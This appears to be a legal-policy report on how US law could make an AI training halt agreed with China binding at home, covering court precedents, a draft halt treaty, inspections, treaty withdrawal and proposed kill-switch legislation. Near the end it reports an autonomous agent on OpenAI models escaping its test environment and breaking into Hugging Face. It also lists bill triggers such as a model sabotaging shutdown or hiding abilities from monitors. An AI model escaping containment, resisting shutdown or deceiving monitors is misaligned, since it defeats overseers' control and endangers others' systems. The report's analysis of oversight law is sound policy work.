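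The company had also known from the start that the Treasury could cancel its attachments, so the Court held that the company had lost no property for which the government owed compensation. Only Justice Lewis Powell did not join that holding. Because Congress had specifically authorised the transfers, Rehnquist placed them in the strongest of Justice Jackson's categories.

### Suspending the lawsuits

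Reagan's suspension of the claims was harder to justify. Rehnquist reasoned that IEEPA did not authorise it, because a lawsuit seeking to establish that Iran owes money is not itself a transaction in Iranian property. The government also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, which lets a president use means short of war to free Americans whom a foreign government has wrongly imprisoned. The Court was reluctant to rely on that act because Congress had passed it to deal with countries that refused to recognise the citizenship of naturalised Americans.

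The Court upheld the suspension anyway because Congress had long acquiesced in the practice Reagan was following. Presidents had settled Americans' claims against foreign governments by executive agreement for generations, including at least ten times since 1952. One of those settlements, with China, was for $80 million. Congress had supported the practice. In 1949 it created a commission to distribute the money from these settlements, and it repeatedly amended the law to deal with new ones. When Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, the Senate's report said that nothing in the act should impede the settlement of claims.

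Rehnquist wrote that past practice does not create a power by itself, but that a long practice that Congress knows about and accepts raises a presumption that Congress consents. He also gave some weight to IEEPA and the Hostage Act as signs that Congress wanted presidents to have broad discretion in this kind of crisis. The government's case was stronger because the claimants could still win money from the tribunal, which eventually awarded Americans more than $2.5 billion. Congress had also held hearings on the accords without disapproving of them.

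Rehnquist stressed at the beginning and end of the opinion that the decision was narrow. The Court set no general guidelines and did not hold that presidents have "plenary power to settle claims". It upheld this settlement because it was necessary to resolve a major foreign policy dispute and because Congress had acquiesced. Critics argued that the reasoning would be hard to limit to this case, since the Court had inferred consent from statutes that did not cover what the president did.

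So far the Court has mostly read *Dames & Moore* narrowly. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it refused to extend the precedent beyond claims settlement. The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling calls *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow". A draft on The ALI Adviser still cites the case for the point that courts give significant weight to long practice when both Congress and the executive appear to have accepted it.

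### Destroyers for bases

Franklin Roosevelt had less support from Congress when he made a deal with Britain in 1940. Britain faced a German invasion and wanted old American destroyers, but Roosevelt doubted that Congress would agree in time. On September 2 his government exchanged fifty of these ships for the right to build naval and air bases on British territory from Newfoundland to British Guiana, and he told Congress the next day.

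Roosevelt's attorney general was Robert Jackson, who twelve years later wrote the steel seizure opinion. Jackson advised that the president could acquire the bases on his own authority, because the United States was taking on no future obligation that needed the Senate's consent. The Constitution gives Congress control over government property, so for the transfer of the ships Jackson relied on an 1883 law on disposing of old naval vessels. But in June 1940 Congress had forbidden the transfer of any warship unless the chief of naval operations certified that it was not essential to the country's defence. Jackson advised that the admiral could certify the destroyers if the bases would add more to the country's defence than the destroyers did.

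Attorney General Robert Jackson rejected part of the British request, concluding that a 1917 law barred Roosevelt from sending small torpedo boats still under construction. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin nevertheless condemned the opinion as a dangerous expansion of presidential power. No court ruled on the exchange of destroyers for bases.

The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 gave later deals a much firmer basis by letting the president supply weapons to any country whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States. Justia's *International Agreements Without Senate Approval* calls the act the most extensive authority to make executive agreements that Congress had ever given a president.

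A president could cite the exchange as an example of acting first and getting a statute later. But Roosevelt was trading ships the government already owned, whereas the American training run in the opening case belongs to a company.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including China and the United States, to limit its uranium enrichment and admit inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. After Congress failed to block this political commitment, Obama could carry out the American side without a new law. Many of Congress's sanctions laws already let a president waive particular sanctions for some months at a time after making certain findings. Obama used those waivers and revoked several sanctions orders that presidents had issued under IEEPA. The main relief began in January 2016.

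The waivers made the deal quick to carry out and easy to abandon. In May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving, and his administration restored the sanctions in stages by November. Iran began to exceed its uranium limits the following year. China was a party to the deal, so its negotiators would know this history well and might ask what would stop the next president from letting an AI company resume training.

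Waivers can also only lift restrictions. Obama could lift those that Congress had imposed and had allowed him to suspend, but a president who wanted to halt training would need to impose a new one. Carter likewise met most of his obligations under the Algiers Accords by releasing Iranian money that he had frozen himself. The main burden that he and Reagan placed on Americans was the suspension of their lawsuits, and the Court relied on decades of past practice to uphold that suspension.

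### The tariff truce with China

Trump has already used an emergency statute to carry out bargains with Beijing. In August 2025 he kept higher tariffs on Chinese goods suspended while trade talks continued, citing the emergency he had declared over trade deficits, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs* (2025). That autumn he reached a wider deal with Xi Jinping. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese promises to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, remove controls on rare earth exports and end retaliation against American chip companies. Trump then extended the tariff suspension.

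In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA did not authorise those tariffs. The government had told the justices that international agreements reached in reliance on the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion. Chief Justice Roberts, in a part of his opinion joined by two other justices, cited that figure as a reason to doubt that Congress had handed over so much power in vague words. A president who had promised China a halt should expect the same response from at least those three justices. The importance of the promise would not make up for missing authority, and might lead them to check more carefully whether the authority existed.

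### What a president could deliver by morning

If the Chinese government wanted an answer the next day, the president could offer several things and start carrying them out at once.

**Government projects** are the easiest to pause. The president can order the Pentagon and the Energy Department to stop their own training runs. Many federal research contracts also let the government order a contractor to stop work under that contract for up to ninety days, though the government may have to pay for the delay. A longer pause would raise legal problems because a 1974 law restricts the president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. A binding promise to limit military models could also fall under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961.

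**Exports** are nearly as easy, because the Commerce Department can grant or refuse licences without a vote in Congress. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that Washington had eased some controls on AI chips as the two governments reduced tensions, while Beijing had suspended its controls on rare earths until November 2026. However, more licences for the same chips might not persuade China to concede much. According to Lawder and Chiacu, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. Better chips would be a more attractive offer, but they would also help China train the models that the deal was meant to stop.

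IEEPA was written for **foreign transactions**. The president could stop Chinese developers from renting processors in American data centres, or stop Americans from financing a training run abroad. A recent model is the Treasury rule, based on an IEEPA emergency, that took effect in January 2025 and barred Americans from investing in certain Chinese AI projects, including those training a model with more than 10^25 computing operations. The president could also freeze the American assets of a Chinese developer that broke the agreement, and keep them as a bargaining chip in Rehnquist's sense.

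None of this would stop the American company's run, which is what China would most want stopped. The president could ask the company to pause voluntarily. After September's public calls for slower development, its executives might agree, especially if they believed their Chinese rival was stopping too. The president could then tell Beijing that the company had stopped, but could not promise to keep it stopped if the executives changed their minds.

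### Why acquiescence would not support a domestic halt

A general ban on domestic training would have to rest on one of the two grounds in *Dames & Moore*. The statutory ground is weak, and the case weakens it further. The Court held that a suit against Iran for money was not a transaction in Iranian property, so it is hard to see how an American company's work on its own computers could be a transaction in Chinese property. The government would be asking the Court to read IEEPA more broadly in a purely domestic case than it did in a case about a hostage settlement.

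That leaves acquiescence, which requires something for Congress to have acquiesced in. No president appears to have stopped private research at home by order alone, whether to keep a promise to another government or for any other reason. Presidents have usually controlled research by controlling federal money:

- In 1997 Bill Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning and *asked* privately funded scientists to observe a voluntary moratorium.
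- In 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and encouraged privately funded researchers to join the pause.
- In May 2025 Trump ordered a similar pause in federally funded work. For research without federal money, he told officials to draw up a strategy and to propose legislation wherever they lacked the authority to carry it out.

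Trump's order makes it harder for a later president to defend a claim to general power over private research, because it treated gaps in that power as something for Congress to fill. The gold mine closures of 1942 do not support such a claim either, because they rested on statutes that Congress had passed for the war.

The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models come closest to a new practice, but they concerned access by foreigners, and members of both chambers soon questioned them. Congress has not accepted them as it accepted claims settlements, for which it built a commission and a body of law over decades.

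A president's lawyers would reply that every practice has a first instance, and that Congress could not have legislated for a danger it did not foresee. They would have some support from Rehnquist, who wrote that Congress cannot anticipate every action a president may find necessary, and that its failure to authorise one does not imply disapproval, especially in foreign policy. They could add that Congress has passed many statutes on technology and national security, and that in September seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump to consider a mutual pause with China, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

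But Rehnquist inferred congressional approval from related statutes in a case where Congress had also long acquiesced in the practice and shown no sign of objecting. Seventeen senators cannot consent for Congress, and asking a president to negotiate a pause is different from letting him enforce one without a law. In the tariff case, six justices agreed that no earlier president had found a tariff power in IEEPA, and that this was "strong evidence that it does not exist". Presidents have had IEEPA for nearly fifty years and do not appear to have found a power over domestic research in it either.

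The company could also argue that Dames & Moore, though it lost its lawsuit, could still take the same claim to the tribunal. A developer under a halt would have no comparable remedy unless the government offered compensation, and Congress would have to fund any large compensation programme.

The wording of the promise therefore matters. If the president made a binding promise that no American company would train a more capable model, and a judge then let one resume training, the United States could be in breach within weeks. Under international law, a government generally cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. A non-binding promise would avoid the legal breach, but the president would still do better to promise to stop government training, block foreign runs on American processors, seek voluntary pauses from the companies and send Congress a bill by a fixed date.

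## Making an AI agreement enforceable and lasting at home

If 67 senators approved a halt treaty with China but Congress had not yet passed the bill to enforce it, international law would require the United States to honor the treaty. The company in the imagined crisis could still argue in court that no American law forbids its training run, and it would probably win.

American courts apply a treaty directly to private parties only if it is self-executing, meaning it works as domestic law without a further statute. Otherwise Congress must pass implementing legislation to give the treaty domestic effect.

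### Why the Senate's consent may not bind a company

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows that a treaty is not always enforceable domestically, even though the Constitution calls treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land".

Texas had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder. A treaty on consular relations required the authorities to tell him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, but nobody did. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the treaty in the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and owed each of them a fresh review. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. The Texas courts refused, because state law limited repeated petitions from prisoners.

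The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts read those words as a promise that governments would act later, not an instruction to judges. He wrote that Bush's memorandum could not make up for the missing statute, because turning such a promise into domestic law is a job for Congress, and a treaty ratified without domestic force implicitly forbids the president to supply that force alone. He therefore put the memorandum in the weakest of Justice Robert Jackson's three categories. Texas executed Medellín that August, and the United States remained in breach of its obligation.

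Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that treaties rarely say whether they are self-executing, because countries differ in how they put treaties into effect at home. Negotiators could avoid that problem by writing a clause that made a halt directly binding on companies, but this would still leave two gaps.

Lower courts have held that a treaty cannot fund anything by itself, because the Constitution allows spending only under an appropriation made by law. Mulligan reports that lower courts have also suggested that a treaty cannot create a crime, although the Supreme Court has never decided the point. In a 1925 case about a British ship caught selling liquor off the coast during Prohibition, a federal judge in Connecticut remarked that earlier treaties had been supreme law and yet "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury". He also declined to treat the anti-smuggling treaty before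 him as a criminal statute. A halt would need both money and penalties, so it would depend on the House as well as the Senate.

Nobody has settled whether the House must help implement a treaty. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that it had to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain because the treaty had already committed the nation. James Madison, then a member of the House, replied that a chamber with no choice would merely carry out the will of others. The House approved the money by 51 to 48. A House that opposed an AI halt could make Madison's argument and refuse.

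### A draft halt agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a full draft of a halt agreement in November 2025. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two governments would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would run the system day to day.

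The draft limits training by counting computing operations:

- **Above 10^24 operations**, it bans training a new model.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, a developer must report the run in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Below 10^22**, anyone may train without permission.
- **For models that already exist**, it bans further training above 10^23 operations.

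These limits are low. The reporting duty that Joe Biden imposed in 2023 began at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level of the draft's ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, four times the ban's level. They chose a low cap because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power each year. Because algorithms keep improving, the draft also bans research that would make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train. This ban covers funding, teaching and publishing such research, as well as designing more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

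To make the caps verifiable, each country would have 120 days to find and register every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. These clusters would have to be kept in declared facilities and monitored continuously. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so an unregistered cluster below the limit would be of little use for breaking the ban.

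The draft's responses to violations escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The parties promise not to retaliate against a justified action. Read literally, that promise would bar the United States from retaliating if China disabled an American data centre that was breaking the rules. Senators would almost certainly attach a reservation to that article.

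The draft leaves domestic law to each government. Each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" large training runs and must enact or amend statutes as necessary to penalise banned research. In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court read similar wording as a commitment to future action, so an American judge would be very unlikely to apply the draft directly to a company.

### What a treaty can and cannot authorise

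Congress could ban frontier training under its power over commerce, without a treaty. A treaty might help with less commercial cases, such as a university laboratory or a hobbyist with twenty chips. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court reasoned that if a treaty is valid, Congress may pass the legislation needed to implement it, even on subjects that would otherwise belong to the states. The case concerned migratory birds. Two federal judges had held that an early law protecting the birds invaded the powers of the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out, which the Court upheld. Some scholars think this extra power comes only with Article II treaties. If they are right, a halt approved by ordinary legislation would have to rest on Congress's usual powers.

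A treaty cannot remove anyone's constitutional rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of Clarice Covert, who had killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England. A court-martial had tried her without a jury under an agreement with Britain that let American military courts try soldiers' families. Justice Hugo Black wrote in the lead opinion that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits, and later majorities have quoted his opinion with approval. A promise to China would therefore not excuse an unconstitutional search of a data centre or an unconstitutional ban on publishing a paper.

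*Bond v. United States* (2014) is more of a warning about drafting. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of a woman who had had an affair with Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose wording was broad enough to cover almost any poisonous substance. All nine justices ruled for her. The majority did not revisit *Holland*, but it would not assume that Congress had meant to take over the punishment of local assaults, traditionally a state matter. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas wanted to abandon *Holland*'s reading of Congress's power. AI training has no comparable history of state control, so *Bond* is a smaller threat to a halt law. Still, Congress would be wise to state exactly how many operations or chips bring someone under the law,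 and whether it means to include students and hobbyists.

None of the three cases deals with the draft's most unusual feature, the authority it gives foreign officials over private conduct in the United States. A Chinese inspector could stop a medium-sized training run in Texas by withholding a signature. The head of the technical body could immediately lower the caps for thirty days. The two governments on the council could amend the agreement without going back to the Senate or Congress.

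A federal appeals court faced a milder version of this problem in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006). The countries in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, meet regularly to decide how much of a banned pesticide each may still use. The environmental group argued that the EPA had allowed more than the latest decision permitted. The court refused to treat such decisions as binding domestic law, because doing so would raise serious doubts about letting an international body legislate for Americans.

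Congress could reduce those doubts by having an American official adopt each new limit as a regulation and sign each refusal of permission. A company would then have someone to sue, and a judge would have an ordinary federal decision to review. But an official who is free to reject a new limit can put the United States in breach of the agreement, and China would notice that the official had this choice.

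### The laws that each duty would need

Existing statutes would support parts of the Institute's draft, mostly where foreigners or federal money are involved.

| Duty in the draft | Existing authority | Statute still needed | Likeliest constitutional challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training caps | IEEPA for foreign customers' runs; nothing that clearly covers domestic ones | A ban above the cap, licences below it, and penalties | Giving foreign officials power over American companies |
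| Registration and monitoring of chips | Information demands under the Defense Production Act, while it is in force; export licences for chips sent abroad | A permanent register, a ban on large undeclared clusters, and money to move chips and compensate owners | Taking property without compensation |
| Limits on research | Conditions on federal grants; controls on sharing technology with foreigners; secrecy orders on patent applications | A narrow definition of banned research, penalties, and a way to get a ruling in advance | Free speech and vagueness |
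| Inspections | The owner's consent; inspections under the Defense Production Act for that act's own purposes | A warrant procedure, protection for trade secrets, and an exemption from export controls for inspectors | Unreasonable searches |
| Action against violators | IEEPA sanctions on foreign violators; limited military force on the president's authority, which is disputed | Penalties at home, and authorisation for major uses of force abroad | Due process at home; Congress's power to declare war abroad |

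The property problem is partly a matter of cost. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use eminent domain, its power to buy private property for public purposes even if the owner doesn't want to sell. They would leave large data centres in place and privately owned, but monitor them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a declared facility and use them remotely. The government would pay less under this arrangement, but owners barred from using their chips for the work they bought them to do would still ask a court for compensation.

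The research limits carry the greatest legal risk. The proposal compares them to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have never finally decided whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government obtained an order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Nuclear weapons design is also a much smaller field than machine learning, which universities teach to undergraduates. Under the proposal, governments would begin with the funding and publication of research. Congress could cut off federal funding with little legal difficulty, but a ban on publication would be a prior restraint.

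### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The closest American model for AI inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The convention bans chemical weapons and lets inspectors from an organisation in The Hague visit private chemical plants. According to the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the act authorises the government to make companies submit declarations and open their sites to inspectors.

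The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, a few days before it took effect. Congress did not pass the act implementing it until October 1998, and the Commerce Department did not publish its rules for industry until the end of 1999. As a result, American chemical companies made their first declarations almost three years late. The draft halt agreement allows 120 days for registering chips, and the United States could meet that deadline only if Congress passed the implementing law before the agreement took effect.

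**Consent and warrants.** The government must first ask the owner for permission. Under the U.S. Code, the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government can then ask a judge for a warrant, normally at a hearing that the owner does not attend. What it must prove depends on the type of inspection:

- For a *routine inspection*, it needs an administrative warrant. The judge must issue one promptly if an official swears, among other things, that the convention is in force for the United States and that the site is subject to inspection. Nobody has to suspect the company of anything.
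- For a *challenge inspection*, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, the U.S. Code's *Section 6725 warrants* requires a criminal search warrant. The government must show probable cause and describe exactly what it wants to search and seize.

After that, anyone who wilfully refuses entry or obstructs the inspectors breaks the law. The original civil penalty was up to $25,000 a day, a negligible sum for a frontier developer, but the act also allows up to a year in prison.

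Routine visits would transfer to AI fairly easily, but challenge inspections would be harder. The draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site. An American official would have to persuade a judge to issue a warrant within that time, perhaps based on Chinese intelligence that Beijing did not want to reveal in an American court. Probable cause also requires a suspected crime, so the criminal ban on large training runs would have to exist first. No country appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons convention, so nobody knows how well the procedure works under pressure.

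The chemical weapons act does not provide for continuous monitoring, since its warrants cover particular visits. Congress could instead license large clusters on the condition that their operators accept inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that slaughterhouses may not operate without federal inspectors on site. The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, but in 2015 it said it had recognised only four (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels.

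A company could also cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto it for up to three hours a day. The Court exempted ordinary health and safety inspections that are a condition of a licence. American inspectors would fit that exception well, but a company would surely argue that Chinese officials stationed in its data centre would not.

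**Trade secrets.** The chemical weapons act restricts disclosure of the confidential information that companies hand over, and punishes officials who leak it. It lets a company sue the American government for losses that the international inspectors cause. It also forbids sending samples from an American site to a foreign laboratory. An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team. Congress barred the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining inspections, so that companies would not fear unrelated fines.

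AI companies would demand more, because the information at risk is worth more. The draft requires a developer to show the technical body all the code and data for a medium-sized training run and, on request, copies of the model. Inspectors may not carry data away, but the technical body must pass everything it receives to both the American and Chinese governments, so a developer's methods could legally reach Beijing. Under current rules, showing controlled technology to a Chinese inspector in the United States would also count as an export to China, so Congress or the Commerce Department would have to exempt the inspectors. The proposal would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, which would limit the exposure but give each side weaker evidence about the sites it most distrusts.

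The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny any inspection that may threaten national security. Arms control specialists criticised this provision because the convention contains no such exception and other countries could claim the same right. If the United States and China each had this exception in an AI halt agreement, they could block inspections of the military data centres where a secret project would most likely be hidden.

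The Institute's draft gives the president much the same power in another way. Every council member must agree to a challenge inspection, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, removes that veto by letting a majority of a fifteen-member council order an inspection. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the Institute's founder and its president. Majority voting would be a better check on cheating, but it would be harder to get through the Senate, where members would ask why foreign governments should be able to outvote the United States on a search in Virginia. *A Tentative Draft* says that its writers are not well versed in international law.

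### How presidents leave treaties

A partner country giving up its own AI development would want to know how easily the United States could withdraw from the agreement. The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but does not mention how to end one.

The decision to withdraw from treaties has shifted towards the president. In 1798 Congress declared four treaties with France no longer binding. For most of the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate authorised withdrawals in advance or approved them afterwards. Presidents began acting alone around 1900, a practice that became much more common under Franklin Roosevelt and that presidents now treat as normal. George W. Bush withdrew the country from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Trump withdrew it from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. In January 2026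 he announced that the country would leave the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

The Supreme Court had its best chance to rule on the practice in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). Jimmy Carter had decided to recognise the government in Beijing and to end the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Court ordered the case dismissed, but no opinion won a majority:

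- Four justices, led by William Rehnquist, called the dispute a political question that the other branches should settle between themselves.
- Lewis Powell thought it was too early for a court to decide, because the Senate had not formally opposed Carter.
- William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, but only because ending the treaty was part of recognising Beijing.

The Court therefore never decided whether a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval when Congress is silent, or whether Congress may forbid withdrawal. Lower courts have since relied on Rehnquist's opinion to dismiss similar suits, including one by 32 members of Congress against Bush's treaty withdrawal in 2002. Powell's reasoning suggests a case might go differently if Congress had acted first.

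### Can Congress close the exit?

Congress has limited the president's power to leave NATO, the military alliance with Canada and most of Europe. Section 1250A of the defence act that Biden signed in December 2023 forbids a president to withdraw without either the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also bars spending money on an unauthorised withdrawal. One of its two main sponsors was Marco Rubio, who later became Trump's secretary of state.

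The law would put a withdrawing president in the weakest of Jackson's categories, but the Justice Department concluded in 2020 that the power to leave treaties belongs to the president alone. It found that even a statute requiring 120 days' notice to Congress before the country left the Open Skies Treaty was unconstitutional. Mulligan notes that this was the first time the executive branch had claimed the power as exclusive. The opinion binds only the executive branch, and some scholars think it overstates the president's authority.

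It is also unclear who could enforce a limit on withdrawal. A company freed from a halt would have no reason to sue, and worried members of the public could not. That leaves Congress, and *Two Paths to Congressional Litigation Against the Executive Branch* (Nash, 2026) examines whether it has standing to sue. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that individual members usually lack standing, so the House or Senate would probably have to authorise a suit as a body.

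In September 2026 Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act to strengthen the law on leaving NATO. Raufoglu (2026), in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, reports that the bill would require a president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal. Any step towards leaving would lapse after thirty days unless Congress approved it, and the bill provides for fast court review. An AI agreement could use the same terms, although thirty days would be long enough to begin a large training run.

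The form of the agreement matters here too, and it is a reason to prefer approval by both chambers. In 2018 the Justice Department advised that Trump could leave the North American trade agreement without asking Congress, but it reasoned that a president may leave such an agreement unless the statute approving it restricts withdrawal. By the executive branch's own account, then, Congress may be able to control withdrawal from an agreement it approved by ordinary legislation, while under the 2020 opinion it cannot control withdrawal from an Article II treaty. Government lawyers might try to extend the 2020 argument to both, but Congress would have a better case with a congressional-executive agreement that has an explicit exit clause.

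### What a partner could rely on

China's leaders have seen an American president end a treaty, since Carter ended the one with Taiwan for their benefit. More recently, in April 2026, Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, although the NATO law had been in force for more than two years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). Officials told Raufoglu in the autumn that there were no plans to abandon NATO's members, but Woloshyn (2026) writes in *NATO's New Reality* that trust in the United States has already been shaken. The law may have made a formal exit harder, but it cannot make allies confident that a reluctant president would defend them. A president could similarly stay in a halt agreement while delaying inspections and declining to prosecute violators.

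Implementing legislation gives a partner country some protection, because a president who leaves an agreement does not repeal the statute by doing so. The statute's effect after withdrawal depends on how Congress wrote it. To get a warrant for a routine chemical weapons inspection, an official must swear that the Chemical Weapons Convention is in force for the United States, so the government could no longer get these warrants after withdrawing. If Congress made it an ordinary federal crime to exceed a cap on AI training, that law would remain in force until Congress repealed it, and a later administration could prosecute a company that broke it.

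Congress would hesitate to bind American companies while China was free to race ahead, and would want the cap to end if China cheated. If the president alone could decide whether China had cheated, the cap would be almost as easy to escape as the agreement. Congress could instead require its own vote, or a finding by several named officials backed by evidence that the intelligence committees could examine, but either would slow the response to real cheating.

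The Institute's draft tries to make leaving difficult. It permits withdrawal if "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests, but requires twelve months' notice, four times what the chemical weapons convention requires. During that year, the departing country must remove its large chip clusters from its territory or permanently disable them. For the United States, this would mean depriving private companies of equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars. No president could do that without a statute and compensation, and one who wanted to leave in order to resume training would have no reason to ask for either.

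Scher and colleagues mention a remedy that does not depend on American law, though they leave it out of their draft agreement. Each government could let the other install switches in its chip clusters that would permanently shut them down. A president who abandoned the halt would then risk losing the computing power needed to benefit from leaving. Congress would first have to accept that Beijing could disable American data centres at any time, including during a dispute unrelated to AI.

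## Emergency procedures that Congress could fix in advance

Congress took eighteen months to pass the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. In an AI emergency it might have hours, so several members want to settle now who may stop a model, on what evidence and for how long. None of their bills has passed, and the federal arrangements specific to dangerous frontier models are still voluntary.

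### What companies have agreed to

The executive order of June 2, 2026 on early government access to frontier models does not define which models it covers. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sixty days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for coverage.

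A draft of the order that leaked in May had allowed up to ninety days of early access. Trump called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, saying the order might get in the way of the American lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, thought even that draft was about as modest as a federal intervention could be. They warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared. Seventeen days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that took two of its models offline.

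A company that refuses to show its model to the government breaks no law, and the June order gives no official the power to delay the model's release. Officials who wanted to stop the release would have to use a general statute, such as the export control law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) is also voluntary. Trump signed it on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. On December 3 the White House said the companies would form their teams and hire auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).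 A company that missed the deadline might be embarrassed or face a complaint that it had misled customers or investors, but it would not be fined for breaking the accord.

Companies that slow development together also risk antitrust lawsuits. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to slow frontier development, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing both companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI, of illegally coordinating. The president can protect such agreements under the Defense Production Act, but does not appear to have done so for AI. On September 25 OpenAI independently paused training of its most capable models, and it is free to resume at any time.

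### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent was running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, that had left their test environment. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the break-in happened during an internal evaluation of how well its models could carry out complex cyberattacks.

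Days later, on July 23, House members introduced two bipartisan bills that would let a cabinet secretary stop a model. The text of one is dated July 13, so its sponsors probably drafted it before the news broke.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require companies to keep the technical means to turn off their models, and would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, order a shutdown.

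The bill would cover a company that offers an AI system to others, built the system with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. CISA would update these definitions every year. Until it changed them, the bill would not cover a well-funded laboratory that trained a powerful model but sold nothing.

The secretary may issue an order after determining that one of these incidents has occurred:

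- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model conceals an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it;
- unintended conduct by a model kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

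Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident and could range from suspending particular accounts to shutting the model down. When CISA writes its rules, it must also consider ensuring that companies can take milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

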